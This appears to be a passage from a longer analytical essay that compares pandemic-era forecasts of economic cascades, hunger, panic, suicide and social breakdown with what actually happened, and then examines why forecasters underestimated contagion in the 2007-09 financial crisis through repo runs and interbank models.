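The American unemployment forecast, which VoxEU (2020) reprinted, did not estimate how job losses would spread. It averaged two counts of exposed workers, about 66.8 million in jobs at high risk of layoff and 27.3 million in jobs that involved close physical contact, to get 47 million. Adding the 5.8 million people already unemployed and dividing by a labour force of 164.5 million gives an unemployment rate of 32.1 per cent. The calculation assumes that all 47 million lose their jobs and that none of the unemployed finds one.

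The actual unemployment rate was 14.7 per cent in April, when employers cut 20.5 million jobs (Beach, 2020), and had fallen to 11.1 per cent by June (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2020). James Bullard, president of the St. Louis Fed, defended the estimate in the bank's *Assessing Second-Quarter Unemployment amid the Pandemic* (2020). He noted that officials had misclassified some laid-off workers as employed, and that counting them as unemployed would have raised April's rate to 19.5 per cent. Others had no work to do but stayed on the payroll because the government was paying their wages.

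Bullard's corrections account for only part of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The better defence is that the forecast explicitly excluded paid leave and government support, so it describes what might have happened without them. Newspapers that repeated the 32 per cent figure usually omitted that condition. The published range of 10.5 to 40.6 per cent also contained the outcome, but it was wide enough to cover anything from a bad recession to a depression worse than that of the 1930s.

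The World Food Programme warned that acute hunger could nearly double in 2020, from 135 million people to 265 million, and that up to three dozen countries could suffer famine. The number rose to 155 million across 55 countries, and analysts judged that famine was likely in one part of South Sudan. The agency was asking for money at the time, and donors who gave more in response may have helped prevent what it warned of. But the count reached 258 million in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine disrupted grain exports, although the 2022 count covered more countries.

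Business owners were too pessimistic about their own survival. In a survey of small American firms in spring 2020, fewer than half expected to be open in December if the crisis lasted four months. Economists at the Federal Reserve later estimated that about 200,000 establishments closed permanently in the pandemic's first year beyond the roughly 600,000 that close in a normal year.

### Which inputs an industry cannot do without

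The British forecasts depended heavily on how much each industry needs the others. *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020), published on 22 May, before the official figures for the second quarter, forecast that output in that quarter would be 21.5 per cent lower than at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1 per cent.

The model divides the economy into 55 industries. Each day, an industry produces the smallest of three amounts: what its customers have ordered, what its available workers can make, and what its stocks of inputs allow. Shortages pass to customers, and lost orders pass to suppliers. If inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the limit they set is the smallest value of *S*/*A* across all inputs, where *S* is the stock of an input and *A* is the amount needed for one unit of output.

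National accounts list everything an industry buys. For steelmakers, this includes restaurant meals, probably for canteens and entertaining clients. In a model that requires every input in fixed proportions, closing restaurants would therefore stop steel production. The constant-elasticity formula used for German gas makes the opposite error if every input has the same elasticity, because it would allow steelmakers to replace iron with restaurant meals.

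Pichler and colleagues asked the research firm IHS Markit to survey 30 industry analysts. For each pair of industries, the question was whether production could continue for two months without the input. An answer of 1 meant that the input was critical, 0 that it was not, and 0.5 that it was somewhere in between. Suppose a steelworks has all the iron and energy it needs but only a fifth of some other input. The effect on its output depends on the rating of that input:

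| Treatment of the scarce input | Steel output |
|---|---|
| Critical, or fixed proportions for every input | 20% |
| Half-critical | 60% |
| Not critical | 100% |

*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reran the model after the event with six sizes of labour shock and five rules for inputs. When the rule required every input in fixed proportions, the modelled economy shrank by about half under either of the two largest shocks, more than twice the real fall. The survey-based rules gave much more accurate results for the same shocks.

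But an accurate total is weak evidence that a model is right. Assuming fixed input proportions gave a total within 4 to 6 points of the actual figure when combined with a labour shock that was far too small. A forecaster can thus overestimate spread, underestimate direct damage and still get close to the right total. The close match in May was also partly luck. When Pichler and colleagues repeated the forecast with better data on stocks and the same approach to inputs, it missed by 2.5 points. The forecasts for individual industries missed by an average of 12 to 14 points.

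Some of the model's largest errors were too optimistic. It predicted car production at about 63 per cent of normal in the second quarter, but the actual figure was only slightly above 20 per cent. Air transport fell to 3 per cent of normal, against a prediction of about 50. The model assumes that imports never run short, and Pichler and colleagues suspect that carmakers either lacked foreign parts or closed voluntarily to protect their staff. The OECD's trade figures fit voluntary closures or weak demand better, since trade in car parts fell less than trade in finished cars and recovered sooner. But those figures cover the whole world, and a shortage of one part can stop a factory.

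Some results remain implausible even with the survey. In one test, cutting repair and installation services by 80 per cent halved the model's total output within a month, although that industry makes up less than half a per cent of the economy. A month without mechanics would be serious, but the model doesn't let factories train their own staff to do repairs or postpone the less urgent ones. Lockdowns never cut repair work far enough to test this prediction.

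Pichler and Farmer found that losses from the same initial shock also varied widely with the rule suppliers used to share out scarce goods. Losses were lowest when an imaginary planner sent supplies where they did the most good. Real firms lack the planner's knowledge, but they can raise prices, find substitutes and favour urgent orders, all of which the study leaves out.

The estimates of direct damage could be wrong as well. Pichler and Farmer start from a possible loss of 31 per cent of German production before any losses spread, but German output fell by only about 10 per cent in the second quarter. Restrictions were lighter for some weeks of that quarter, which explains part of the difference, but Germany also let most of its factories stay open. Any forecast that started from 31 per cent would have been far too high, even if it modelled the spread realistically.

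### American meatpacking in spring 2020

Meatpacking came closer than most industries to the breakdown MacKenzie described. Workers stood close together for long shifts, many shared transport and housing, and attendance bonuses may have encouraged some to work while ill. A few very large plants handle much of the US meat supply. One pork plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, could slaughter 19,500 hogs a day, about 4 per cent of the national total. It closed in April after an outbreak among its workers. On 13 April JBS announced that it would close a beef plant in Greeley, Colorado, with a similar share of the country's cattle slaughter. At least 15 plants had closed by 27 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 Disrupts U.S. Meat Supply; Producer Prices Tumble*.

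Lusk, Tonsor and Schulz (2020), in *Beef and Pork Marketing Margins and Price Spreads during COVID-19*, followed slaughter from day to day. These are the changes from the same period in 2019, with the late May figures from Lusk, in *Update on Meat and Livestock Markets*:

| Period in 2020 | Cattle | Hogs |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | About +5% | About +5% |
| Week ending 2 May | −35% | −35% |
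| Late May | −10% to −15% | −10% to −15% |
| First week of June | About −5% | Slightly above 2019 |
| End of June | Level with 2019 | Above 2019 |

On the worst weekdays, slaughter was about 40 per cent down. Extra Saturday shifts made up some of the difference.

The plant closures were a common-mode failure, because the same virus struck many plants with similar working conditions. The disruption then spread to farmers, who had nowhere to send finished animals and had to keep feeding them or, in some cases, kill them. It also spread to grocers and restaurants, which competed for less meat. The wholesale price of beef rose from about $210 per hundred pounds before March to a record $459 in the week ending 15 May. Cattle prices did not rise with it, so the gap between the two, which covers the packers' costs and profits, nearly quadrupled from $89 to $347. The wider gap led to lawsuits and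 a federal investigation of the largest packers. Lusk and colleagues show that such a gap can open without collusion, because a closed plant reduces both the demand for cattle and the supply of beef.

A sudden change in where people ate had already strained the system. *COVID-19 and the U.S. Meat and Poultry Supply Chains* (Vaiknoras, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) reports that Americans spent just over half of their food money away from home in early 2020 and only 34 per cent in April. In the week ending 15 March, grocery stores sold 75 per cent more meat than a year earlier. Suppliers could not simply send the restaurants' share to grocery stores because, for example, chicken for restaurants typically comes frozen in 40-pound units, while grocery stores sell it fresh in small trays.

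Grocery sales of meat stayed high during the closures, although shoppers found some empty shelves, faced limits on purchases and paid more for meat than in 2019. Vaiknoras and colleagues think large stocks in cold storage helped. Shoppers could also substitute chicken, since weekly chicken slaughter never fell more than 7 per cent below the previous year. Nobody is sure why chicken plants did so much better, but they may use more machines and fewer workers per square foot.

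On 28 April, President Trump signed an order that classed meat plants as essential infrastructure. Slaughter reached its low point that same week. Some closures had been temporary from the start, with Greeley due to reopen on 24 April, and companies were already putting up partitions, spacing workers out and checking temperatures. The available evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the recovery was due to the order. Ag Proud's *Meat-packing facilities recover capacity utilization rapidly* (2020) reports that slaughter of steers and heifers, the main source of beef, had recovered from 41 per cent below the previous year to 4 per cent below by the week ending 13 June. Wholesale prices were generally back within their five-year range by mid-June.

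Over the eight weeks from 5 April, packers slaughtered 1.14 million fewer cattle than in the same weeks of 2019. This shortfall was about 3.4 per cent of a normal year's total, and packers slaughtered many of the animals later. A forecaster who assumed the worst week's decline would last all year would have overestimated the annual loss about tenfold.

This recovery depended partly on workers risking infection. By 31 May, 16,233 people at 239 meat and poultry plants had caught COVID-19, and 86 had died. Reopening a plant counts as adaptation when measured by meat supply, but it could also expose staff to further infection, which production figures don't capture.

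### Private adjustment and public money

Partitions in meat plants, remote work and new suppliers kept goods and services moving, while government money mostly kept people who had lost their jobs from cutting their spending, which would have put others out of work.

The British accounts for the second quarter of 2020 show how well this link held. Pichler and colleagues report that output fell by 21.5 per cent on the figures they used, and profits by 26.7 per cent, but wages and salaries fell by only 1.1 per cent. The state was paying most of furloughed workers' wages. Household consumption still dropped by a quarter, mainly because shops and restaurants were shut and people feared infection. Households saved much of the money, which they could spend once businesses reopened.

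According to Agence Europe's *WTO revises upwards its forecast for a recovery in world merchandise trade* (2021), the WTO listed government support as one of three main reasons for the recovery in trade, followed by adaptation by households and businesses. The two are hard to separate, since a family that adapted to lockdown by buying a desk and a laptop may have paid for them with a government cheque.

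IMF staff estimated in April 2021 that the fall in world output could have been three times as large without policy support. That would have been a loss of about 10 per cent, close to McKibbin and Sidorenko's worst case, which involved ten times as many deaths. The estimate calls for caution because it comes from a model, as no large economy went through 2020 without help, and because the IMF had urged governments to spend. If it is even roughly right, public policy prevented more loss than occurred, and forecasters who expected a much deeper slump may have judged the danger correctly but underestimated the response.

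Estimates for single programmes are less favourable. The United States lent about $800 billion to small firms and wrote off the loans of those that kept their staff. Economists led by David Autor calculated that this preserved two to three million jobs for a year, at a cost of $170,000 to $257,000 each. Only a quarter to a third of the money reached workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. The government paid quickly by making few checks, so most of the money went to owners and suppliers of firms that would have survived without it. This was a very large example of the problem facing a government that lacks supply records like Hungary's.

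Central banks intervened in the financial half of Korowicz's loop. In March 2020 investors were selling even government bonds, and many companies could not borrow. The Federal Reserve bought huge quantities of government bonds and promised to buy corporate bonds too. Companies could borrow again almost at once, before the Fed had bought any of their bonds, and it eventually used only about $14 billion of a possible $750 billion. A credible promise can stop a run cheaply because each lender mainly fears what the others will do. It would not have helped if physical supply, such as oxygen production or hog slaughter, had failed.

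Writing in 2012, Korowicz expected a second rescue like that of 2008 to fail. By 2020 interest rates were already low and most rich countries owed more than they had in 2012, yet their rescue was larger than the first and it worked. It also contributed to the inflation of 2021 and 2022. Poor countries could borrow much less and gave their people far less help.

The rescue did not restore every job quickly either. American employment fell to 86 per cent of its pre-recession level in April 2020 and was still 6.5 million jobs below that level in June 2021, when world trade was already setting records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Rates During the COVID-19* (2021).

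## Pandemic forecasts of panic and social breakdown

Supplies can also fail because frightened customers empty the shops or frightened workers stay at home. In 1906 the American journalist Alfred Henry Lewis wrote that "there are only nine meals between mankind and anarchy", and writers on collapse have repeated versions of the line ever since. The idea adds a step to a cascade like MacKenzie's. After about three days without food, people would stop obeying the law, the police would be unable to cope, and drivers would be too afraid to restock the shops. The unrest would then prolong a shortage that a few convoys could have ended.

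### What people do in disasters

Researchers have studied real disasters since the Second World War and found little of the panic that the sociologist Lee Clarke describes in films, where it strips away a veneer of social responsibility and exposes the selfishness underneath. Quarantelli (1994) concludes in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* that looting and violent crime are rare during the emergency itself, at least in industrialised countries. Reported crime and arrests usually fall, and although busy police officers might record less, surveys of residents don't show a surge of victims either. Rumours of looting are far more common than looting, and typically reach 70 to 90 per cent of people in a stricken area.

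*Disaster Response*, a review by the sociologist Kathleen Tierney for the American resilience programme CARRI, finds that panic is also rare. Tierney defines it as irrational, purely individual behaviour in which people stop caring what happens to others, so running from a fire doesn't count. When an Air France jet caught fire at Toronto in 2005, all 309 people on board got out in about three minutes. After the Kobe earthquake in 1995, more than 1.2 million people volunteered to help. Neighbours usually carry out most of the early rescues, partly because they know who is missing and where to dig.

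Fewer events count as panic under Tierney's narrow definition. People can die in a crush at a badly designed exit without anyone having panicked in that sense. Most of the disasters were also short and local. Survivors could expect outside help, which gave them a good reason to keep to the rules, but forecasts of collapse describe places where no help is coming.

Tierney notes that panics do happen in financial markets. When people leave a burning building in an orderly way, they can usually all get out, but the last depositors to reach a failing bank may lose their savings. Calm behaviour in fires and earthquakes therefore doesn't show that the bank runs in Korowicz's forecast are unlikely.

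### St. Croix, New Orleans and elite panic

Looting did become widespread on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, and in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. According to Tierney, looting is more likely when destruction is vast, emergency services break down, food and water run short, and trapped people don't know when help will arrive. Deep inequality, high crime and police corruption before the disaster add to the risk.

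These cases give the nine-meals idea some support, because many people in New Orleans took goods they needed to survive. But even on St. Croix, where a large share of the population joined in the looting, Quarantelli found no authenticated case of a private home, school or hotel being looted. Hunger also isn't necessary for looting. After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, well-off residents looted Chinatown once its inhabitants had fled, at first in view of the police.

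In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argue that people in charge may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, though they call their argument "evocative, not definitive". Tierney's signs of elite panic, as listed in Wikiwand's *Elite panic*, include an obsession with property crime, a readiness to use deadly force and a habit of acting on rumour. All three appeared in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Two days after the storm, amid reports of violence that often proved false, the mayor ordered police to leave search and rescue and stop looters. Later that week, officers shot unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

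Fear of panic can also delay the warnings that people need in order to adapt. In March 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had played the virus down because "I don't want to create a panic". In February, by contrast, behavioural scientists had advised the British government that large-scale rioting was unlikely and that altruism would probably predominate.

### Panic buying

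*Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) examined panic buying in Britain using data from 17,093 households that scan everything they bring home. On 14 March 2020, nine days before lockdown, spending on staples such as pasta, rice and tinned food was more than 80 per cent higher than a year earlier, and spending on household supplies such as soap and toilet paper was nearly 75 per cent higher.

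Very few shoppers bought extreme amounts. McKevitt, in *Accidental stockpilers driving shelf shortages in the UK*, reports that only 3 per cent of dried pasta buyers and 6 per cent of liquid soap buyers took extraordinary quantities. Most of the increase in purchases came from more households than usual buying these products. O'Connell and colleagues calculate that a limit of two items per customer would have reduced the average rise in the 30 most affected categories only from 44 per cent to 34 per cent.

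NHH's *United Kingdom* reports that supermarkets took £10.8 billion in the four weeks of heaviest buying, 20.6 per cent more than a year earlier. That is about £1.8 billion extra, or five days of groceries for the average household. Some of this extra spending replaced restaurant meals. According to Logistics Manager's *Toilet roll sales up 60% as accidental stockpilers drive sales*, people normally spent more than £4 billion a month on food and drink outside the home, much of which was about to move to supermarkets.

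The timing indicates that stockpiling caused most of the early spike in spending, and the switch to eating at home caused most of the later increase. Pubs and restaurants could stay open until 20 March, so the switch explains little of the peak on 14 March and none of the extra soap. Spending on staples and household supplies had fallen back close to normal by the start of lockdown. Spending on fresh food, drinks and sweets rose less before lockdown and more during it, mostly because people were eating at home. The two effects can't be separated exactly for March, because some people had stopped eating out before the government closed restaurants.

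The rush ended quickly because households with full cupboards had little reason to keep buying. It left the country with about as much food as before, and the food that had moved from shops to kitchens still served as a buffer. But households in the highest social group increased their purchases of the affected products by 54 per cent, against 33 per cent in the lowest, so protection was weakest for the households that a shortage would hurt most.

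Britain as a whole did not run short of food. *The dietary impact of the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that households bought 280 more calories per adult per day, including meals out, between March and July 2020 than before the pandemic. The average hides hardship, since the country's largest food bank network gave out a third more parcels in the following year. One change in eating habits lasted. IFS's *Takeaways and meal delivery* finds that in early 2022 people were still getting 50 per cent more calories from takeaways, and fewer from cafés, pubs and restaurants.

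### Suicide

In May 2020 researchers at the University of Sydney warned that the downturn could cause 750 to 1,500 extra suicides a year in Australia, an increase of 25 to 50 per cent, for up to five years. Suicides instead fell from about 3,300 in 2019 to about 3,100 in 2020.

Australia was not unusual. Pirkis, John and colleagues (2021), in *Suicide trends in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected official monthly suicide figures from 21 countries, with national data for ten and data from particular areas for the rest. For each place they fitted a model to the months before April 2020, allowing for existing trends and, where the data permitted, the seasons. They compared the suicides recorded from April to July with the number the model predicted. A ratio of recorded to predicted suicides of 1 means no change, and 0.9 means 10 per cent fewer than expected.

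Pirkis and colleagues found no statistically clear increase in suicides anywhere they studied and a clear decrease in 12 places. The ratio of observed to expected suicides was 0.94 in Japan, 0.90 in California, 0.81 in the Australian state of New South Wales and 0.74 in Ecuador. All the countries were rich or upper-middle-income, so the result is weak evidence about places where lockdown left people without food or savings. The researchers suggest that extra mental health services and financial support may have helped.

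Four months is also a short period. John, Pirkis and colleagues (2022), in *Suicide Trends during the COVID-19 pandemic*, extended the work to 15 months and again found no increase in most places. But *Have Deaths of Despair Risen during the COVID-19 Pandemic?* reports that suicides in Japan fell for three months and then rose. Ryu, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in suicide deaths before and after the COVID-19 outbreak in Korea*, found that South Korea's total for the pandemic matched earlier trends, while suicides among women and people under 34 exceeded them. American suicides fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 but reached a record of roughly 49,500 in 2022. The forecasts of an immediate wave were wrong, but it is much harder to tell whether the pandemic contributed to the later increases, because many other things had changed by then.

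### Evictions, lockdown rules and volunteers

In August 2020 a group of American housing researchers estimated that 30 to 40 million people could be at risk of eviction within months. At two or three people per household, that is about four times the number of households landlords take to court in a normal year. Evictions on that scale did not happen. In September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, banned most evictions for non-payment. Its order cited the estimate, which is unusually direct evidence that a forecast helped prevent what it predicted.

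Landlords filed roughly half the usual number of eviction cases in 2021. The Supreme Court ended the ban that August, but filings then rose slowly, partly because federal money covered unpaid rent, and were close to their old level by 2023. Homelessness rose later, from about 580,000 people on one night in January 2020 to about 770,000 in January 2024. Most of that increase came after 2022, and higher rents and the arrival of many migrants explain much of it.

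In early March 2020, British officials argued against acting too soon, partly because they expected people to tire of restrictions. Yet in January 2021, during the third national lockdown, more than nine in ten participants in a large University College London survey still reported following most of the rules. Participants may have overstated their compliance, and the survey relied on volunteers. Compliance was much weaker when rules were harder to follow. In another British study, only 43 per cent of people with symptoms said they had fully isolated, and those in financial hardship or with young children were among the least likely to do so.

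Volunteers came forward faster than organisers could use them. About 750,000 people offered to help the National Health Service within days of its appeal in March 2020, three times the original target, and many never received a task. Neighbours also set up thousands of mutual aid groups to deliver food and medicine to people who could not go out. Quarantelli and Tierney would have predicted this pattern, although the pandemic lasted far longer than the disasters they had studied.

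### What got worse

The United States suffered several serious harms, some of which faded while others lasted.

| Measure | Before the pandemic | Worst point | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murders per 100,000 people | About 5 | Nearly 7 (2021) | 5 (2024) |
| Deaths from drug overdose | 70,600 | 107,900 (2022) | About 73,000 (year to August 2025) |
| Average maths score at age 13 to 14 | 282 | 274 (2022) | 274 (2024) |
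| Pupils missing a tenth or more of school days | 15% | 28% (2022) | About 23% (2024) |
| Average confidence in major institutions | About 33% | 26% (2023) | 28% (2025) |

Murders in the United States rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020, the largest one-year increase in modern records. Property crime fell by about 8 per cent, so Quarantelli's finding that crime drops in an emergency held for theft but not for murder. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the pandemic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other rich countries had lockdowns without a comparable rise and much of the American increase followed the police killing of George Floyd in late May. The increase has since reversed: the Council on Criminal Justice, a research organisation, found that homicides in 35 large cities fell by a further 21 per cent in 2025, and expected the national rate to be the lowest since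 at least 1900.

Overdoses killed far more people than the feared wave of suicides might have. A widely reported forecast from May 2020 put extra American deaths from suicide, alcohol and drugs at 75,000 over ten years, with a range of about 28,000 to 154,000. Between 2020 and 2023, overdoses alone killed about 129,000 more people than they would have if deaths had stayed at the 2019 level. Fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, was already pushing deaths up before the pandemic, so the virus and the lockdowns can't explain all of the additional deaths. But a forecast based only on the link between unemployment and despair would have missed the effect of the drug supply, and the deaths continued long after unemployment had fallen.

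Lost learning has been more persistent than violence. In spring 2020 the testing organisation NWEA projected that pupils would return that autumn with about 70 per cent of a normal year's progress in reading and less than half in maths. Results that autumn were better than projected, especially in reading, but scores then fell further as disruption continued. In 2024 the average American pupil was still nearly half a school year behind 2019 levels, and reading scores at ages 9 to 10 and 13 to 14 had dropped again since 2022. Weaker pupils had been losing ground since before the pandemic, so school closures are only part of the cause.

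There was also political unrest, but shortages did not cause it. Between 15 and 26 million Americans may have joined the protests after George Floyd's death. About 95 per cent of the events were peaceful, but rioting and looting in some cities caused insured losses of more than $1 billion. Quarantelli had distinguished looting in disasters from looting in riots, which local people do openly, against chosen targets and with some support in their community. His research on hurricanes therefore did not show whether people in a country under strain would riot over a political grievance. In January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming an election result, but Congress resumed its count the same night.

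Confidence in institutions rose at first in the emergency and then fell below its earlier level. In one series of American surveys, the share of people with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals dropped from 72 per cent in April 2020 to 40 per cent in January 2024. Such a loss may cause harm only in the next emergency, if fewer people follow medical advice.

### How well social scientists forecast these changes

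In April and May 2020, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues asked 717 scientists, mostly psychologists, how American society would change (*On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*, 2023). On the ten measures that could be checked after six months, the scientists got the direction of change right 50.5 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance and about as well as ordinary Americans did.

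Accuracy varied widely by outcome. Eighty-nine per cent of scientists correctly expected more depression after six months, and 54 per cent predicted the right direction of change for violent crime, but only 17 per cent did so for loneliness and 13 per cent for life satisfaction. Even where most scientists got the direction right, they usually predicted too large a change.

After a year, accuracy fell to 35.1 per cent. This figure rests on only five measures, so a shared mistake on two or three of them could make it worse than guessing, however many scientists took part. The starting point was also an exceptionally bad month, April 2020, so a forecaster who correctly expected people to be worse off than in 2019 could still be wrong about whether they would be worse off than in April.

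Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, set a harder task. They gave teams of researchers 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams predicted monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams, some of them new, received six more months of data and predicted the remaining six months.

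Grossmann and colleagues scored each forecast by dividing its average error by the average month-to-month change in the earlier data. If a measure normally moved by one point a month and a team missed by three points on average, the score was 3. They compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a straight trend line, and a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds changes drawn at random from the past.

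In the first tournament, the researchers were on average no more accurate than the public. They clearly beat all three statistical methods on only one of 12 measures, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second tournament, they did so on five measures, all concerning racial or gender bias, but their errors on political polarisation were about twice those of a straight-line forecast.

The extra data reduced the average error for the same six months from 2.54 to 1.99 among teams that entered both tournaments. Teams did better if they used past data, kept their models simple or included someone who had published on the subject, but their confidence did not predict their accuracy.

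The scientists in Hutcherson's study mostly used intuition and tended to exaggerate change. Many of the teams in Grossmann's study relied too heavily on recent data and underestimated the sudden shifts of the pandemic's first months, several of which then began to reverse. Expert opinion about a society's mood, whether alarming or reassuring, therefore deserved little weight in 2020.

Neither study included questions about food riots or government failure, so neither can show whether social scientists overestimated the risk of breakdown. The evidence on that comes from how people behaved, mostly in richer countries that kept food on sale and kept paying many people who could not work. Sudden breakdown was rare there, but forecasters often missed slower harms or misjudged their size.

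## Cases where the spread was worse than expected

Before and during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, officials and economists underestimated how much damage would spread. Their error was larger than that of forecasters of the pandemic's effects, who mostly overestimated the spread.

### The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009

In early 2007 a growing number of Americans fell behind on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. *The economic outlook* (Bernanke, 2007), the Federal Reserve chairman's testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 28 March, judged that the effect on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained". The variable-rate subprime loans in trouble made up slightly less than 10 per cent of mortgages, most other borrowers were still paying, and employment was growing. Bernanke did list greater spillover into jobs and spending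 as a risk. At a later committee hearing, Senator Charles Schumer told him that the subprime mess "has not been contained".

The Fed kept underestimating the damage from the 2008 financial crisis. *Monetary Policy during the Financial Crisis* (Kohn and Sack, 2018) reports that in April 2008 Fed staff expected unemployment of 5.5 per cent at the end of 2009, about half a point above the rate at the time. It reached almost 10 per cent, so the rise was roughly ten times the forecast. Even in late October 2008, six weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, Fed policymakers expected only slightly more than 7 per cent. Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice-chairman during the crisis, and Sack blame models with "elementary financial sectors" and a lack of comparable experience. The Fed also had misleading early data. In August 2008 the figures showed that the economy had grown at 1.75 per cent in the first half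 of the year, but later revisions showed that it was already shrinking.

*The Crisis*, a lecture Blanchard gave in November 2008 (Blanchard 2009), compares the initial financial losses with the resulting loss of output. Losses on subprime loans and securities were estimated in October 2007 at about $250 billion. The IMF, where Blanchard was chief economist, expected the world to lose $4.7 trillion of output relative to its earlier trend, nearly twenty times as much. If the two figures measured the same kind of loss, *R* in the branching model would be about 0.95. The direct damage was also larger than first estimated. By early 2008, expected losses on mortgage securities had doubled to around $500 billion, but the expected output loss was still more than nine times that.

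The size of the initial loss explains very little about how far a crisis spreads. Bernanke (2012), in *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response*, points out that world stock markets sometimes lose more in a single day than subprime mortgages lost in the whole crisis. The fall in technology shares after 2000 wiped out more than $8 trillion and led to a short, mild recession, while the fall in American house prices wiped out nearly $7 trillion and led to a much worse one. Bernanke's main explanation is that many kinds of investor shared the losses on technology shares, whereas the mortgage losses were concentrated in banks and other firms that had borrowed heavily. Blanchard admitted that he had expected the United States to withstand falling house prices better than most countries, because packaging mortgages into securities would spread the losses widely.

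### Runs, forced sales and falling collateral

Many of these firms financed themselves through repurchase agreements, or repo. In a repo, a bank sells a bond and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This amounts to a short-term loan with the bond as collateral. The lender protects itself by lending less than the bond is worth, and the gap is called a haircut. With a 20 per cent haircut, a $100 bond raises $80.

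Gorton and Metrick (2009), in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, calculated that the average haircut on collateral other than government bonds rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50 per cent in late 2008. Much smaller increases can force large sales. Suppose a bank buys $100 million of bonds with $5 million of its own money and borrows the rest at a 5 per cent haircut. If lenders raise the haircut to 10 per cent, its $5 million supports only $50 million of bonds, so it has to sell half. If bond prices also fall by 2 per cent, the bank loses $2 million and its remaining $3 million supports only $30 million of bonds, so it has to sell more than two-thirds of them.

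When lenders raise haircuts, borrowers have to sell bonds, which pushes prices down for every other holder of similar bonds and gives lenders a reason to raise haircuts again. Most failures between infrastructures spread in one direction, but this is a loop of the kind Korowicz describes. A run can start even without any bad loans. As Blanchard explains, if lenders refuse to lend because they fear a bank will fail, the bank has to sell its assets at very low prices, and the losses then justify the refusal.

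Economists disagree about which run did the most harm. *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) found that repo backed by privately issued asset-backed securities fell almost to zero, but this removed only $182 billion of funding. An earlier presentation of the work puts the fall in asset-backed commercial paper, another form of short-term borrowing, at $662 billion. The repo run still mattered because it hit a few large dealer banks hard.

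After Lehman failed on 15 September 2008, a money market fund that held its debt could no longer repay investors in full. Investors pulled out of similar funds, which had been lending to companies as well as banks. Banks hoarded cash and refused loans, households and firms spent less, and by the end of the year American employers were cutting more than 500,000 jobs a month. Banks in rich countries also reduced lending to their subsidiaries abroad, which then had to sell assets or lend less. Koh and Yu (2020), in *A Decade after the 2009 Global Recession*, report that world output fell by 1.8 per cent in 2009 and world trade by 9.9 per cent.

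Panic was only one cause of the downturn. Households had borrowed heavily against their homes, and many would have cut their spending when house prices fell, whatever happened to the banks. To compare the two causes, Bernanke (2018), in *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit*, used daily market data to separate the loss of confidence in mortgages, the run on short-term funding, the panic over securitised loans and the doubts about banks' solvency. He tested how well each predicted monthly economic figures from 2006 to 2012. The run and the securitisation panic were by far the best predictors, and the loss of confidence in mortgages was a much weaker one. Bernanke led the bank rescues that this result supports, so he is not a neutral judge, and two other studies he cites found that panic and housing both played a significant role.

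Adaptation partly explains why the crisis was a deep recession rather than a collapse. Developing countries as a group still grew by 1.6 per cent in 2009. Koh and Yu find that those with large currency reserves and room for government spending generally did better, while those that relied on short-term foreign loans did worse.

Blanchard was also puzzled that the price of oil had risen enormously by mid-2008 with little visible effect on output, although economists blamed similar rises for the recessions of the 1970s. He suggested that economies had become less fragile in some ways and more fragile in others. A forecaster who had learned from the 1970s could therefore have overestimated how far damage would spread from oil prices and, in the same year, underestimated how far it would spread from mortgages.

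### Why models of bank contagion found little danger

By August 2007, central banks had been simulating bank failures for years. Upper (2007) reviewed the results that month in *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*. The same month, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held subprime securities.

In most of the simulations, the researcher assumes that one bank fails and that its lenders lose a fixed share of what they lent. Any lender whose loss exceeds its capital fails too, and the process repeats until no more banks fail. For example, a bank with $8 million of capital that has lent $15 million to the failed bank survives if it loses 40 per cent of the loan ($6 million), but fails if it loses 60 per cent ($9 million).

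Few of the simulated scenarios produced a chain of bank failures. In the worst plausible cases for Belgium, Britain, Germany and Italy, the banks that failed held 15 to 20 per cent of the banking system's assets. Upper warned against trusting these results too far. The simulations left out runs by depositors and lenders, mostly assumed that banks could sell assets at full value, and usually started with every other bank in good health. An Austrian study that let one shock weaken many banks together found that the banks' similar risks mattered more than their loans to each other.

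The models may have been right about the one channel they covered, losses on loans between banks. Upper (2011), in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, knew of no bank that had ever failed because of such losses. But governments rescued almost every important institution that was about to fail in the crisis, which weakens this evidence. Young and Glasserman (2014), in *How likely is contagion in financial networks*, stress that loss of confidence and falling market values can magnify a shock well beyond direct losses on loans.

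Theory could describe the danger at the time. In the same month as Bernanke's testimony, Gai and Kapadia (2007) showed in *Contagion in Financial Networks* that a financial system can be "robust-yet-fragile", with a low chance of contagion but extremely wide effects if it starts. They added that surviving large shocks in the past was no reliable guide to the future. Researchers later added hoarding and forced sales to a model of lending between banks, and *How the interbank market becomes systemically dangerous* (2016) reports that the modelled system became less stable as 2008 approached. This was a much easier test than a forecast, because the model's designers already knew what they needed to explain.

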